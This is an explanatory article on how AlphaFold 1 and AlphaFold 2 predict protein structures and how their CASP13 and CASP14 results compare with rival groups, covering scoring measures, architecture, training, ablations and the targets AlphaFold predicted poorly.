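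The method's design limited it in two ways. The potential reflected what the alignment implied about a whole family of proteins, and AlQuraishi points out that its lowest point corresponds to the family's average fold. This made it of little use for predicting how a single mutation changes a structure. Marcu, Tăbîrcă and Tangney (2022), in *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*, add that nothing forced the predicted distances to be possible in three dimensions. The network could predict that residue A was 5 Å from B, B 5 Å from C, and A 20 Å from C, and the folding step would have to find a compromise.

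DeepMind switched to gradient descent for its first-choice models about halfway through the contest. Senior, Evans and colleagues (2020) describe the team's three systems in a companion paper, *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*. Two of the systems assembled fragments much as Rosetta does, except that a neural network generated the fragments. The team relied on these two for the early targets, until it found that gradient descent worked at least as well. When the team later ran gradient descent on the early targets, it did better on average than fragment assembly in every difficulty class. AlphaFold's official scores therefore come from a mixture of methods and probably slightly understate how well the final method performs.

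### How the leading academic methods differed

*AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019), the peer-reviewed version of the blog post, compares AlphaFold with the methods of Jinbo Xu's and Yang Zhang's groups. All three methods used alignments and deep networks. They differed mainly in how much of the networks' information they passed to the folding step.

| | Zhang | Xu (RaptorX) | AlphaFold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
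| The network predicts | contacts | probabilities of distances | probabilities of distances |
| The folding step uses | contacts, templates and a general energy function | a lower and an upper bound for each distance | the whole distribution for each pair |
| Folding program | I-TASSER | CNS | gradient descent |
| Templates | yes | no | no |

Xu's group published its switch from predicting contacts to predicting distances only weeks before the CASP results, and AlQuraishi thinks the group and DeepMind had the idea independently. Pearce and Zhang name DMPfold as a third system that made the same switch that year. Xu's software used the mean and variance of each predicted distance distribution to set a permitted range. The program CNS then built the protein's structure from these ranges.

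Reducing a predicted distance distribution to a range discards information. Suppose the network assigns equal probability to 6 Å and 14 Å for some pair of residues and almost none to the distances in between. The mean is 10 Å and the standard deviation is 4 Å, so a range of one standard deviation on either side of the mean runs from 6 to 14 Å and allows 10 Å, despite its low probability. AlphaFold's potential instead has two minima, near 6 Å and 14 Å, and the predictions for other pairs can determine which distance fits the structure better.

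I-TASSER, the folding program from Zhang's group, was much more elaborate than AlphaFold's but was given less information about distances. It could also use templates, which helped a lot when a good one existed. Its energy function was meant to apply to any protein, whereas AlphaFold built a new potential for each target.

Xu later said DeepMind's approach had been broadly similar to those of other teams using AI, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. Networks for contact maps, predicted distances and potentials specific to one protein all existed before AlphaFold, which supports Xu's view. AlQuraishi credits DeepMind with making the combination work, with the learned reference state, and with a deeper network than anyone had applied to the problem before.

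### Several measures of the lead

The runner-up in most rankings was Zhang's expert group. AlphaFold's lead over its closest rival ranged from large to negative, depending on the targets and the score:

| Measure | Domains | AlphaFold | Closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed z-score, FM | 31 | 52.8 | 36.6 |
| Summed z-score, FM and borderline | 43 | 68.3 | 48.2 |
| FM and borderline domains with TM-score of at least 0.7 | 43 | 24 | 14 |
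| Summed z-score, all classes, floor at 0 | 104 | 128.1 | 108.2 |
| Summed z-score, all classes, floor at −2 | 104 | 120.4 | 107.6 |
| Average GDT_TS, all classes | 112 | 70.5 | 71.7 |

AlphaFold's lead was larger when only FM and borderline domains were counted than when template-based domains were included, because the other groups had no good templates for the FM and borderline targets.

### Targets without templates

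The z-scores for FM and borderline domains combine GDT_TS with QCS, a score for how well a model reproduces the arrangement of helices and strands. On these 43 domains, AlphaFold averaged about 1.6 standard deviations above the field and Zhang's group about 1.1. Senior and colleagues compared the two groups domain by domain and found that a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand if the groups were equally good.

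Those totals use the best of each group's five models. In their assessors' slides, *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*, Abriata and Dal Peraro instead based the official ranking on each group's first-choice model. The same groups came out on top whether they used GDT_TS, QCS or both, so AlphaFold's win did not depend on the choice of scoring formula.

Counts of accurate models are easier to interpret than z-scores, but they depend on the accuracy threshold. AlphaFold reached a TM-score of 0.7 on 24 of the 43 domains, ten more than the next method. It reached the stricter threshold of a GDT_TS of at least 70 on only 11. Its average GDT_TS was 61.4, enough for roughly the right topology but not for accurate details. Senior and colleagues warned that nobody could yet rely on such models for a detailed understanding of hard structures.

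The count also depends on which domains are included. *CopulaNet*, a later paper on a rival method, considers only the 31 FM domains and reports that AlphaFold reached a TM-score of at least 0.7 on 12 of them. This would match the figure of 24 only if AlphaFold also reached 0.7 on all 12 borderline domains. More likely, the two papers chose differently among AlphaFold's five models.

Press reports made the lead look much larger. SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that AlphaFold accurately predicted 25 of 43 proteins and that the runner-up got only three right. AlphaFold's figure is close to the published 24, but the next method had 14 accurate models, not three. The press figures may be counts of wins, meaning domains on which a group had the most accurate model. A group that came a close second on every domain would have no wins, however accurate its models were.

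The assessors' own count of best models was also much closer than 25 to three. They inspected the leading models by eye, and AlphaFold had nearly twice as many of the best ones as the next group. Several groups could share credit for a target. AlphaFold could hardly have had a meaningful lead on one 77-residue protein, for which 126 submitted models fell into the best cluster and the cluster's representative model was only 1.14 Å from the measured structure.

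Other groups did better than AlphaFold on some targets. Abriata and Dal Peraro list six for which a group outside the top five had the single best model. On one of them, T0998, ZHOU-SPOT was well ahead of everyone else. AlQuraishi gives the same protein as an example of a target on which coevolution-based methods did poorly because it had too few known relatives. AlphaFold still needed some related sequences, though fewer than earlier methods did.

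### The objection to z-scores

CASP also ranked groups by GDT_TS across all 104 domains, 61 of which had templates. AlphaFold led Zhang's group by about 20 points with negative scores set to zero, the margin that Synced (2018) reported, and by about 13 points with the floor at −2. AlphaFold lost 7.6 points under the lower floor and Zhang's group lost 0.6, because AlphaFold had more models that were well below average.

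A contributor to CASP's forum went further and argued that z-scores favour new methods. If a group makes a good model by a standard template-based method, many others will probably have a similar one, so its z-score will be modest. A different method can succeed where the others fail and earn a very high z-score. When the contributor averaged the plain GDT_TS scores over 112 domains, Zhang (71.7) and MULTICOM (71.0) came out ahead of AlphaFold (70.5). The contributor still called AlphaFold an outstanding addition to the field.

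The floor adds to this effect. Suppose the field averages 60 on each of two targets, with a standard deviation of 10. An unusual method scores 90 and 40, and a conventional one scores 67 on both.

| | Unusual method | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Average GDT_TS | 65 | 67 |
| z-scores | 3.0 and −2.0 | 0.7 and 0.7 |
| Total, floor at −2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Total, floor at 0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

The unusual method wins only if its failure doesn't lower its total. CASP uses the floor at zero to avoid discouraging groups from testing new ideas, but the floor makes the total a poor measure of a method's reliability.

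The objection is partly right, because the choice of floor accounts for about 7 of the 20 points in AlphaFold's lead. Even a floor of −2 limits how much a very poor model can lower the score, while a plain average counts it in full. AlphaFold's deficit of 1.2 points in the forum's table adds up to about 133 points over 112 domains, so a handful of very poor models could explain all of it.

However, Xu's RaptorX-Contact entry also predicted distances and came 34th in CASP's table, so being unusual was not enough to do well. Giving extra credit for a model that nobody else can make also makes sense, because it adds more to what the field can do than another copy of a model that ten groups already have. But the plain average is more relevant to a biologist who has a typical mix of proteins and can use only one group's models, and by that measure AlphaFold and the best expert teams were about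 level.

### Targets with templates

AlphaFold used no templates but still did surprisingly well on template-based targets. The official assessment, *Evaluation of template-based modeling in CASP13* (Croll, Sammito and colleagues, 2019), ranked it fourth on first-choice models, behind Zhang's expert group, Seok-refine and Zhang's server, in that order. Seok-refine picked the server model that looked best and refined it.

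AlphaFold's fourth place resulted partly from a misunderstanding. One third of the assessors' score depended on how well each group estimated the errors in its own models. The assessors wanted each atom's error within its domain, but DeepMind estimated the error relative to the whole chain, which can be enormous if the angle between two domains is uncertain. DeepMind's estimates were often 10 to 100 times larger than the assessors expected. Croll and colleagues called DeepMind's reading reasonable and blamed CASP's unclear instructions. Without this part of the score, AlphaFold came first and Zhang's group second.

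The results also depended on how good the templates were. AlphaFold was the top group on the 21 harder targets, whose templates were distant relatives. On two of these domains, its first-choice model scored 12 GDT_TS points more than any other group's. On the 40 easier targets, the groups that modified a template did better than AlphaFold. A close template shows where the side chains go, and AlphaFold did not have that information. On one easy target, its side-chain error was 0.217 on the assessors' scale, compared with an average of 0.247 for all models and 0.156 for the best group.

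GDT_TS and similar scores also missed some differences in AlphaFold's favour. Croll and colleagues checked whether the models were physically plausible and found severe local distortions in those from Zhang's laboratory. In one model from Zhang's server, 28% of the links between residues were twisted or flipped into shapes that proteins almost never adopt. AlphaFold's model of the same domain had about as few unusual backbone angles as the measured structure. The assessors also tested how much each model would help a crystallographer work out a structure from X-ray data. AlphaFold's models were the most useful by a narrow margin, but the Baker laboratory's server did better when the assessors took the groups' error estimates into account.

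### The size of the advance

AlQuraishi compared AlphaFold's 2018 result with the average improvement per round from 2012 to 2016, measured by mean GDT_TS on targets without templates. By this standard, AlphaFold made about 1.8 rounds of progress in one, which the peer-reviewed version describes as "roughly twice the recent rate of advance". The second-best group improved by almost exactly one round's worth, so AlphaFold's lead over it was a little less than one round, or somewhat under two years of progress at the recent pace.

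AlQuraishi advised readers to take the estimate with "a mountainful of salt". The baseline consists of only two steps, a small one from 2012 to 2014 and a large one from 2014 to 2016. AlQuraishi judged the second step about as large as the 2018 advance, so with that step alone as the baseline, AlphaFold's result would be worth about one round of progress instead of 1.8. It would be worth many more rounds if the baseline were the decade before 2012, when there was little progress.

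The targets change from round to round, but easier proteins probably don't explain the higher average, because Kryshtafovych and colleagues found very little difference in the average difficulty of FM targets over the three rounds to 2018. A more serious limitation is that GDT_TS mostly measures whether the overall shape is right. Scores also rose on the stricter GDT_HA, but the best models were much further from a perfect score. Neither score shows whether a model is accurate in the small region where a drug would bind, which may be the only part a chemist cares about.

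Much of the progress in 2018 did not depend on DeepMind. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found a similar but slightly smaller improvement when they averaged the six best groups on each target. Abriata, Tamo and Dal Peraro (2019) report in *A further leap of improvement in tertiary structure prediction in CASP13* that many groups contributed models within 3 Å of the measured backbone for hard domains of under 150 residues. MULTICOM, which came third in CASP's overall table, had also added deep networks to predict distances (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019).

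MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020) reports that many groups soon adapted their systems to work more like AlphaFold, and that Baker's trRosetta used some of DeepMind's ideas. In the *CopulaNet* comparison on the 31 FM domains of 2018, trRosetta had an average TM-score of 0.584 and AlphaFold 0.580, though AlphaFold scored above 0.7 on 12 domains and trRosetta on seven. *CopulaNet*'s own system, ProFOLD, averaged 0.662 and scored above 0.7 on 18 domains. The later systems had an advantage because their developers could test them on proteins whose structures were already public, whereas AlphaFold had predicted them blind.

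## How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

For the 2020 round of CASP, DeepMind built a new system, AlphaFold 2, instead of improving AlphaFold 1. AlphaFold 1's network predicted distances between residues, and a separate program then searched for a structure that fitted them. AlphaFold 2's network produces the structure directly. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how it uses a protein's sequence and related sequences to predict the position of every atom except the hydrogens. ORF8, a 106-residue protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, is a good example to follow through the system. It was one of AlphaFold 2's hardest targets in 2020.

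### Sequences and templates

Like earlier methods, AlphaFold 2 starts with a database search. Standard programs collect related sequences and align them, and another program looks for up to four templates, which AlphaFold 1 did not use. DeepMind's team assembled one of the databases, the Big Fantastic Database (BFD), which covers about 2.2 billion sequences. The team released BFD publicly, and several other CASP teams used it.

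The search found only 19 sequences for ORF8, because this protein varies unusually fast among coronaviruses. The first prediction had low confidence. The team then searched another database and added five sequences (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*).

AlphaFold 2 takes the aligned sequences themselves as input, so it can learn in training which patterns in them matter. AlphaFold 1 received the alignment largely as statistics, such as the couplings of a Potts model.

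### Two tables that correct each other

The network stores its intermediate results in two tables. The MSA table has a row for each sequence and a column for each residue, so ORF8's has 24 rows and 106 columns. The pair table has a row and a column for each residue, so ORF8's has 11,236 cells. Each cell in either table holds a list of numbers whose meaning comes entirely from training. At the start, a cell of the pair table contains little more than the identities of two amino acids and their separation along the chain, plus any information from templates. The network treats all separations of 32 or more residues alike (Hayduk, 2026, *The Annotated AlphaFold2*).

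A part of the network called the Evoformer then updates both tables 48 times. Each of its 48 blocks has the same design but its own learned weights, and works in this order:

1. Cells in the same row of the MSA table exchange information, guided by the pair table.
2. Cells in the same column of the MSA table exchange information.
3. The MSA table updates the pair table.
4. Cells of the pair table update each other in groups of three.

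The first two steps use *attention*, a method from language processing that lets a network control which parts of its input affect which others. Each cell produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network compares the query of cell i with the key of every cell j in the row to get a score:

s<sub>ij</sub> = (q<sub>i</sub> · k<sub>j</sub>) / √c + b<sub>ij</sub>

Here c is the length of the lists, and b<sub>ij</sub> is an adjustment from the pair table. The network converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to e<sup>s</sup>. Cell i then receives the weighted average of all the values.

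Suppose cell i has scores of 2, 0 and 0 with three other cells. It takes about 79% of its new information from the first cell and 11% from each of the others. If the pair table indicates that the second cell's residue is probably close to residue i, and adds 2 to that cell's score, the shares become about 47%, 47% and 6%.

In AlphaFold 1, information had to pass through many layers to cross the map. AlphaFold 2 uses attention, which can connect any two residues in one step. Bouatta and colleagues consider this better suited to proteins because residues far apart in the chain often touch.

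In the third step, the network multiplies the numbers in columns i and j of the MSA table, sequence by sequence, and averages the products. Suppose one of those numbers is +1 for a positively charged residue and −1 for a negatively charged one. The average is −1 if the two positions always have opposite charges, and about 0 if they vary independently and both charges are equally common. The network can therefore detect correlated mutations without a fixed formula for them. Because this happens in every block, a better pair table improves the network's use of the alignment, which improves the pair table further.

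### Triangle updates

For any three residues A, B and C, the distance from A to C cannot be more than the distances from A to B and B to C combined. AlphaFold 1's network could predict distances that violated this constraint, known as the triangle inequality.

AlphaFold 2 has no rule that forbids such a prediction. Instead, it updates the cell for each pair using the cells for the other two sides of every triangle that contains the pair. In simplified form, one of these updates is:

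z<sub>ij</sub> ← z<sub>ij</sub> + f( Σ<sub>k</sub> a<sub>ik</sub> × b<sub>jk</sub> )

where z<sub>ij</sub> is the cell for residues i and j, the network computes a<sub>ik</sub> and b<sub>jk</sub> from the cells for the other two sides, and f is a learned function. For ORF8, the sum over every third residue k means about 1.2 million combinations in each update. A second kind of update uses attention. The cell for i and j collects information from the cells for i and k, with weights that depend partly on the third side, j to k.

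AlQuraishi (2021), in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, draws a general lesson from this design. Many groups, including his own, had tried to impose the triangle inequality mathematically, but DeepMind only made it easy for the three cells to share information and left the rest to training.

Later research suggests that the predicted distances become more consistent, but not steadily. *Match and Correct* (Khire, Manikandan and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenFold, an open-source reproduction of AlphaFold 2. The team passed 552 proteins through the network once, estimated distances from the pair table after each block, and measured how badly they violated the triangle inequality. Violations peaked at blocks 6–10, fell until blocks 20–22, rose to a second peak at blocks 30–34 and then fell again. When the team shuffled the errors among pairs at similar distances, there were many more violations,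 but they rose and fell in a similar pattern. It is therefore unclear how much violations fall because the network specifically corrects the geometry, and how much because the distances become more accurate.

### Placing the atoms

The *structure module* builds a three-dimensional structure from the pair table and the first row of the MSA table, which represents the target protein. It treats each residue's backbone as a rigid triangle of three atoms. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and turns them in eight rounds.

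In each round, the residues exchange information through *invariant point attention*. For each residue, the network generates several points in space, positioned relative to that residue's triangle. The further apart two residues' points are, the less those residues affect each other. Because the points turn with the protein, rotating the whole protein doesn't change the result, so the network doesn't have to learn separately what the same protein looks like from every angle.

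During these rounds, neighbouring residues don't have to stay joined, so AlphaFold 2 can move a misplaced segment without disturbing the rest of the protein. In AlphaFold 1, which described the backbone by its angles, changing one angle in the middle of the chain moved everything after it. Later training of AlphaFold 2 penalises broken links, and a conventional physics program repairs any that remain. According to Jumper and colleagues, this repair makes the predicted structure more realistic but does not improve its GDT.

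Small networks then predict the angles of each side chain, which determine where its atoms go.

### Recycling

AlphaFold 2 feeds its output back into the network three times, so each protein goes through the Evoformer four times. DeepMind calls this *recycling*. To see how a structure develops, the team trained a separate structure module for each of the Evoformer's 48 blocks while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. This gave 192 intermediate structures per protein.

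AlphaFold 2 predicted the two domains of LmrP, a transport protein, correctly within the first few blocks. It changed ORF8's structure several times and needed almost all 192 blocks. The final ORF8 model scored 87.0 GDT, according to the team's CASP slides, *AlphaFold 2* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2020).

AlQuraishi suspects that the network works differently depending on how many related sequences it has. With many, it may get the fold almost directly from correlated mutations, but with few, the later blocks may have to rely on general patterns in how proteins fold.

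### The confidence score

AlphaFold 2 also estimates its own accuracy. Its estimate, pLDDT, predicts lDDT, a score from 0 to 100 that compares the distances between nearby atoms in the predicted structure with those in the measured structure. Calculating lDDT does not require superimposing the two structures, so a wrong angle between two domains has little effect on the score. A small network, trained on predicted structures whose true scores are known, predicts the score for every residue.

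Jumper and colleagues checked pLDDT on 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data. On average, it nearly matched the true score, with a chain at a pLDDT of 90 having a true score of about 89. It was less exact for individual proteins, and the correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.76. A low pLDDT does not always mean a bad prediction, because some stretches of protein have no fixed structure.

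At CASP, the team used pLDDT to rank the predictions of five separately trained versions of the network. All five predictions averaged a GDT_TS of 87.32, and the top-ranked ones averaged 88.01. Always picking the best would have given 88.81. By these reported averages, ranking gained 0.69 of a possible 1.49 points, or 46%. Jumper and colleagues put this share at 86%, which seems to be a mistake. The five predictions were usually so similar that the choice made little difference.

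It mattered much more for ORF8. The team built an experimental version of the network that gave more varied predictions, ran it several times and put the two models with the highest pLDDT first among its five submissions. The top model scored 11.8 GDT_TS points above the average of the five. The team warned against overusing this approach, because trying too many variations to raise pLDDT makes it a less reliable guide.

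### Training

DeepMind trained the network on structures that the Protein Data Bank had released by 30 April 2018. It used pieces of up to 256 residues at first and 384 later. For each piece, the network predicted a structure, and the training software measured its error with a function called the frame-aligned point error:

error = average over k and i of min( |x<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup> − y<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup>|, d<sub>max</sub> )

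Here x<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup> is the predicted position of atom i as seen from residue k, and y<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup> is the true position seen from the same residue. The software repeats the comparison from every residue. If both halves of a protein are right but the angle between them is wrong, the comparison from each residue still counts the atoms in its own half as correct. The limit d<sub>max</sub> stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the total. The function also penalises mirror images, which a comparison of distances alone could not detect because a protein and its mirror image have the same distances between atoms.

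The software then calculates how much each weight in the network contributed to the error and adjusts all the weights together. This is called *end-to-end* training, and it is probably the most important difference from AlphaFold 1. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 1's network to predict distances and angles, so errors in the final fold were not used to improve it. In AlphaFold 2, a misplaced atom leads to changes in every part of the network, including the part that processes the alignment. The search for related sequences is the only step not trained this way.

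During training, the network still had to predict distances, but now only as a side task. It also had to restore residues that the software had hidden or altered in the alignment, which taught it how positions vary together.

Finally, DeepMind trained the system on its own predictions. An early version predicted structures for 355,993 sequences, most of which had no known structure, and the team kept the confident predictions. It then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from the Protein Data Bank. The new network could still learn from the earlier version's predictions because it saw only part of each alignment, which made its task harder. Jumper and colleagues report that this step improved accuracy considerably.

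### Removing parts of the system

To find out which parts mattered, the team ran *ablations*, tests in which it removed or replaced one part and measured the effect. It compared most of the altered networks on 87 CASP domains and 2,261 other protein chains. Jumper and colleagues plot those results without giving exact figures. They do give figures for removing sequence databases, a test they ran on the CASP proteins without retraining the network. One of these databases, MGnify, consists of sequences from environmental samples.

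| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| No BFD | −0.4 GDT on average |
| No MGnify | −0.7 GDT on average |
| Neither BFD nor MGnify | −6.1 GDT on average |
| No invariant point attention | very small loss |
| No recycling | disputed |
| Neither invariant point attention nor recycling | large loss |
| One kind of triangle update instead of two | still high accuracy, but lower than with both |
| No hidden-residue task | substantial loss when there are few related sequences |

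Removing both databases lowered the average score by far more than the two separate drops combined, because either database could largely make up for the loss of the other. The averages also don't show how much the effect differed between proteins. Most scores barely changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points.

Invariant point attention was the most talked-about part of the system, yet the network did almost as well without it, calculating positions directly from the first row of the MSA table. This surprised AlQuraishi, who had reviewed the paper before publication. He argues that invariant point attention and recycling both refine a rough structure, so losing one matters little as long as the other remains. A reader objected in the comments that accuracy clearly drops without recycling. Jumper and colleagues also write that recycling "contributes markedly to accuracy", so the two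 parts are probably not fully interchangeable.

This shows a general weakness of ablations. If two parts do the same job, removing only one makes it look unimportant. The results are still good evidence that AlphaFold 2's accuracy did not come from a single component.

### Known weaknesses

Accuracy falls sharply when a protein has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and improves only slightly beyond about 100. A group of near-identical sequences counts as roughly one, so a long list of close relatives may not be enough. Jumper and colleagues think the network needs the alignment to find the rough fold but not to refine it.

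A viral protein of 2,180 residues shows how much the alignment can matter. CASP released it in pieces. For one piece, a search with only that piece's sequence found few relatives, and the resulting model scored 44.0 GDT_TS. A search with the whole chain found more, and the score rose to 89.0 when the team used the matching part of that alignment. AlphaFold 2 predicted ORF8 well with only 24 sequences, so 30 is only a rough guide. Bouatta and colleagues point out that dependence on related sequences may also make the system insensitive to single mutations.

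AlphaFold 2 is also much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with different proteins, such as a domain that bridges two others in a large complex. The network receives only one chain, so it lacks the information that determines the shape. It often does better when the partners are copies of the same chain. It correctly predicted one protein that exists as three intertwined copies, without any information about the number of copies. But in a protein that assembles into a group of 78 copies, it placed a long sheet at the wrong angle, and its best model scored only 50.5.

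Some proteins have more than one shape, and AlphaFold 2 may confidently predict only one. LmrP, for example, can open towards the inside or the outside of the cell. The network's first five predictions were nearly identical, although the team knew that related proteins had been measured in both shapes. When the team supplied only templates of the other shape, they had little effect, apparently because the alignment of 5,702 sequences outweighed them. The network followed the templates only after the team cut the alignment to 30 sequences.

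The team submitted both shapes. The measured structure faced outwards, with a large molecule in its pore. The closest model from any group was AlphaFold's third choice, which was one of those made with selected templates. AlphaFold's first choice faced inwards. Jumper and colleagues cite a paper that uses measured distances within the protein to argue that the inward-facing shape is also real, although no experiment had yet determined its full structure.

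## How far AlphaFold 2 led at CASP14

In 2018, AlphaFold 1 clearly beat the other groups only on targets without good templates. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 led in every difficulty class and had the best model for almost every target. Its closest rivals came largely from the same laboratories as in 2018 and had improved a lot since.

### The runners-up

David Baker's laboratory took second and third place with two expert entries, BAKER and BAKER-experimental, which built on its program trRosetta. trRosetta uses a neural network to predict the distance and relative orientation of each pair of residues, then, like AlphaFold 1, searches for the structure that best fits these predictions (Huang, Kong and colleagues, 2023, *Protein Structure Prediction*). For 2020 the laboratory also used deep learning to estimate which distances in a draft model were wrong. Kryshtafovych and colleagues explain that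 this let the laboratory concentrate its computing time on the parts that most needed work.

Fourth place went to FEIG-R2, which refined the first-choice models of Zhang-Server, one of Yang Zhang's automated servers. Kinch, Pei and colleagues (2021), in *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round*, looked at the 23 hard targets on which Zhang-Server had scored above 50 GDT_TS, roughly the level at which the topology is right. FEIG-R2 improved 21 of those models, and the average gain was 5 points. On one domain it raised the score from 78.3 to 89.0, within 1.2 points of AlphaFold's. Models that started below 50 tended to get worse, according to the assessors' slides, *CASP14 Tertiary Structure Prediction Assessment*. Refinement therefore generally helped only when the starting model already had roughly the right fold.

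On the 38 hardest domains, 23 of them free-modelling (FM) and 15 borderline, Zhang's servers QUARK and Zhang-Server came fifth and sixth in a ranking that included the expert groups. Zhang's own expert entry came seventh, despite having about two and a half weeks longer per target. It narrowly beat both servers over the full set of targets. Many other expert groups picked and refined server models, and Kinch and colleagues found that these groups generally did worse than the best servers. However, MULTICOM's expert entry, which chose among the models of all the servers, did much better than MULTICOM's own servers.

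The strongest rivals had much the same resources as AlphaFold 2, including deep learning, sequences from environmental samples and templates. Most still predicted distances first and built the structure in a separate step.

### The lead in scores

CASP's main ranking covers 92 domains. AlphaFold 2 had a summed z-score of 244.0, followed by BAKER with 90.8, BAKER-experimental with 89.0, FEIG-R2 with 72.5 and Zhang with 67.9. These totals use a floor of −2.0, so any lower z-score counts as −2.0. (Jumper and colleagues' paper on the contest gives the threshold as ">2.0", evidently a misprint for ">−2.0".) AlphaFold 2's total is the same with the floor at zero, so none of its 92 models scored below the field's average. AlphaFold 1's total had been 7.6 points lower with the floor at −2.0 than at zero.

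AlphaFold 2's total score was 2.7 times as high as BAKER's, but its models were not necessarily 2.7 times as accurate. The total depends on the other entries, many of which were weak, and a single outstanding result can raise it a lot. Pereira, Simpkin and colleagues (2021), in *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14*, therefore ranked groups by their median score, and AlphaFold 2 was again the clear leader.

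The TM-score does not depend on how the other groups did. Huang and colleagues calculated averages for 87 of the domains:

| Class | Domains | AlphaFold 2 | BAKER | FEIG-R2 | AlphaFold's lead over BAKER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBM-easy | 22 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| TBM-hard | 28 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| FM/TBM | 14 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| FM | 23 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
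| All | 87 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

On this scale, which ends at 1, AlphaFold's average fell short of a perfect score by 0.09 and BAKER's by 0.26, almost three times as much. AlphaFold's average was only about 1.2 times BAKER's, but the scale's upper limit keeps that ratio small. As in 2018, good templates narrowed the gap, and the lead was about twice as large on FM targets as on the easiest ones. Lupas, Pereira and Hartmann (2020), in *High Accuracy Assessment in CASP14*, found the same pattern with their own scoring formula.

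AlphaFold's median GDT_TS was 92.4, above the level of about 90 that the organisers consider competitive with experiment. The best of its five models for each domain scored above 70 on 87 of the 92 domains and above 90 on 58. The team's manual adjustments to a few targets added only about one point to the average.

On the 38 hardest domains, AlphaFold's first-choice models averaged 84.6. Kinch and colleagues compared this with the best first-choice model from any other group on each domain, and those models averaged 66.5, 18.1 points lower. No real team could have matched even that average, because it would have had to know the answers to pick the right group's model every time. AlphaFold's lead was uneven, and on about 40% of these domains at least one other group came within 15% of its score.

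AlphaFold had a very large lead on ORF8, the coronavirus protein, scoring 87.0 against 42.9 for the next best first-choice model. That model came from a group that finished 103rd in CASP's table, so the strongest groups had done even worse. The Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a report on that year's conference, notes that both Baker's and Zhang's expert entries got the core of the protein wrong. Both groups got the fold right for a small protein made entirely of helices, but AlphaFold also reproduced a kink in the first helix exactly, while Zhang's helix was almost straight and Baker's bent too little. The same report says that Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, asked what AlphaFold had got right that other models had not, and answered "the details". That answer fits the helical protein better than ORF8, where the other groups had missed the fold itself.

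Jumper and colleagues, in their main paper on the method, express the lead in ångströms. They measured the RMSD of 87 domains after leaving out the worst-placed 5% of residues in each:

| Median error | AlphaFold 2 | Next best group |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 0.96 Å (0.85–1.16) | 2.8 Å (2.7–4.0) |
| All atoms | 1.5 Å (1.2–1.6) | 3.5 Å (3.1–4.2) |

The 95% confidence intervals, in brackets, are far apart, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance in which proteins were tested. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide, so AlphaFold typically placed the backbone to within one atom's width, and the next best group to within two. Leaving out the worst residues lowers every group's error. AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* gives AlphaFold a median backbone error of 1.6 Å by the ordinary measure.

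AlphaFold's lead was larger still for side chains. On seven hard targets with precisely measured structures, its average on a GDT-style side-chain score was 62.6, compared with 29.8 for the next best groups. A model's side chains can be right only if its backbone is nearly correct, so this score partly reflects AlphaFold's advantage on backbones.

CASP scores domains separately, which hid some of AlphaFold's lead. The assessors had split one 576-residue bacterial protein into two domains because the other groups could not predict the whole, but AlphaFold's model of the undivided protein scored 89.4. AlphaFold also did as well on large targets as on small ones, whereas in 2018 groups had come close to atomic accuracy on hard targets only when the protein was small.

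The rest of the field could not reliably recognise how good AlphaFold's models were. In 2020, CASP participants jointly modelled ten proteins of the COVID-19 virus and ran many programs to choose the best model of each. Laboratories later measured two of the structures, and AlphaFold's models were by far the most accurate. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that only one program had ranked an AlphaFold model first, and only for one protein. Programs that favour agreement between models probably failed because AlphaFold's were so unlike everyone else's. An expert choosing among all the models might therefore have passed over AlphaFold's too.

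### How often AlphaFold had the best model

Published counts differ, mainly because they cover different sets of targets:

| Count | AlphaFold's result |
|---|---|
| AlQuraishi, all targets | best on 88 of 97 |
| Kryshtafovych and colleagues, all targets | another group scored higher on four of 96 |
| Kinch and colleagues, FM and borderline targets | best on 36 of 38 |

AlQuraishi wrote within about a week of the results and mentions elsewhere that AlphaFold made 93 predictions. If so, it may not have attempted four of the nine targets on which it was not the best. That would leave five targets on which another group beat it, close to the organisers' four. The 38 hard targets are a subset of the organisers' 96, and Kinch and colleagues compared only first-choice models.

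AlphaFold 2 had the best model more than 90% of the time by any of these counts. In earlier rounds, the leading groups, especially Baker's and Zhang's, had often finished close together. The main exception was AlphaFold 1, which had the best model for only about a third of the targets.

### The targets AlphaFold predicted badly

AlphaFold's first-choice model scored 70 or less on five of the 38 hard domains. AlQuraishi also counted five scores below 70 among all of AlphaFold's predictions, so it probably scored at least 70 on every template-based target. Two of the five domains came from proteins measured by NMR, and the other three came from proteins that form complexes.

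One of the NMR proteins, T1027, moves so much that it has no single shape, and AlphaFold may have predicted one of several. The other, T1029, was one of two hard targets on which AlphaFold was beaten. A server from Daisuke Kihara's laboratory had the best model, and AlphaFold came third. No group did well, and *Assessment of Prediction Methods for Protein Structures Determined by NMR in CASP14* gives the best score as 47. Researchers later reanalysed the NMR data and arrived at a structure that agreed with AlphaFold's model at a GDT_TS of 89, so the original measurement was probably at fault.

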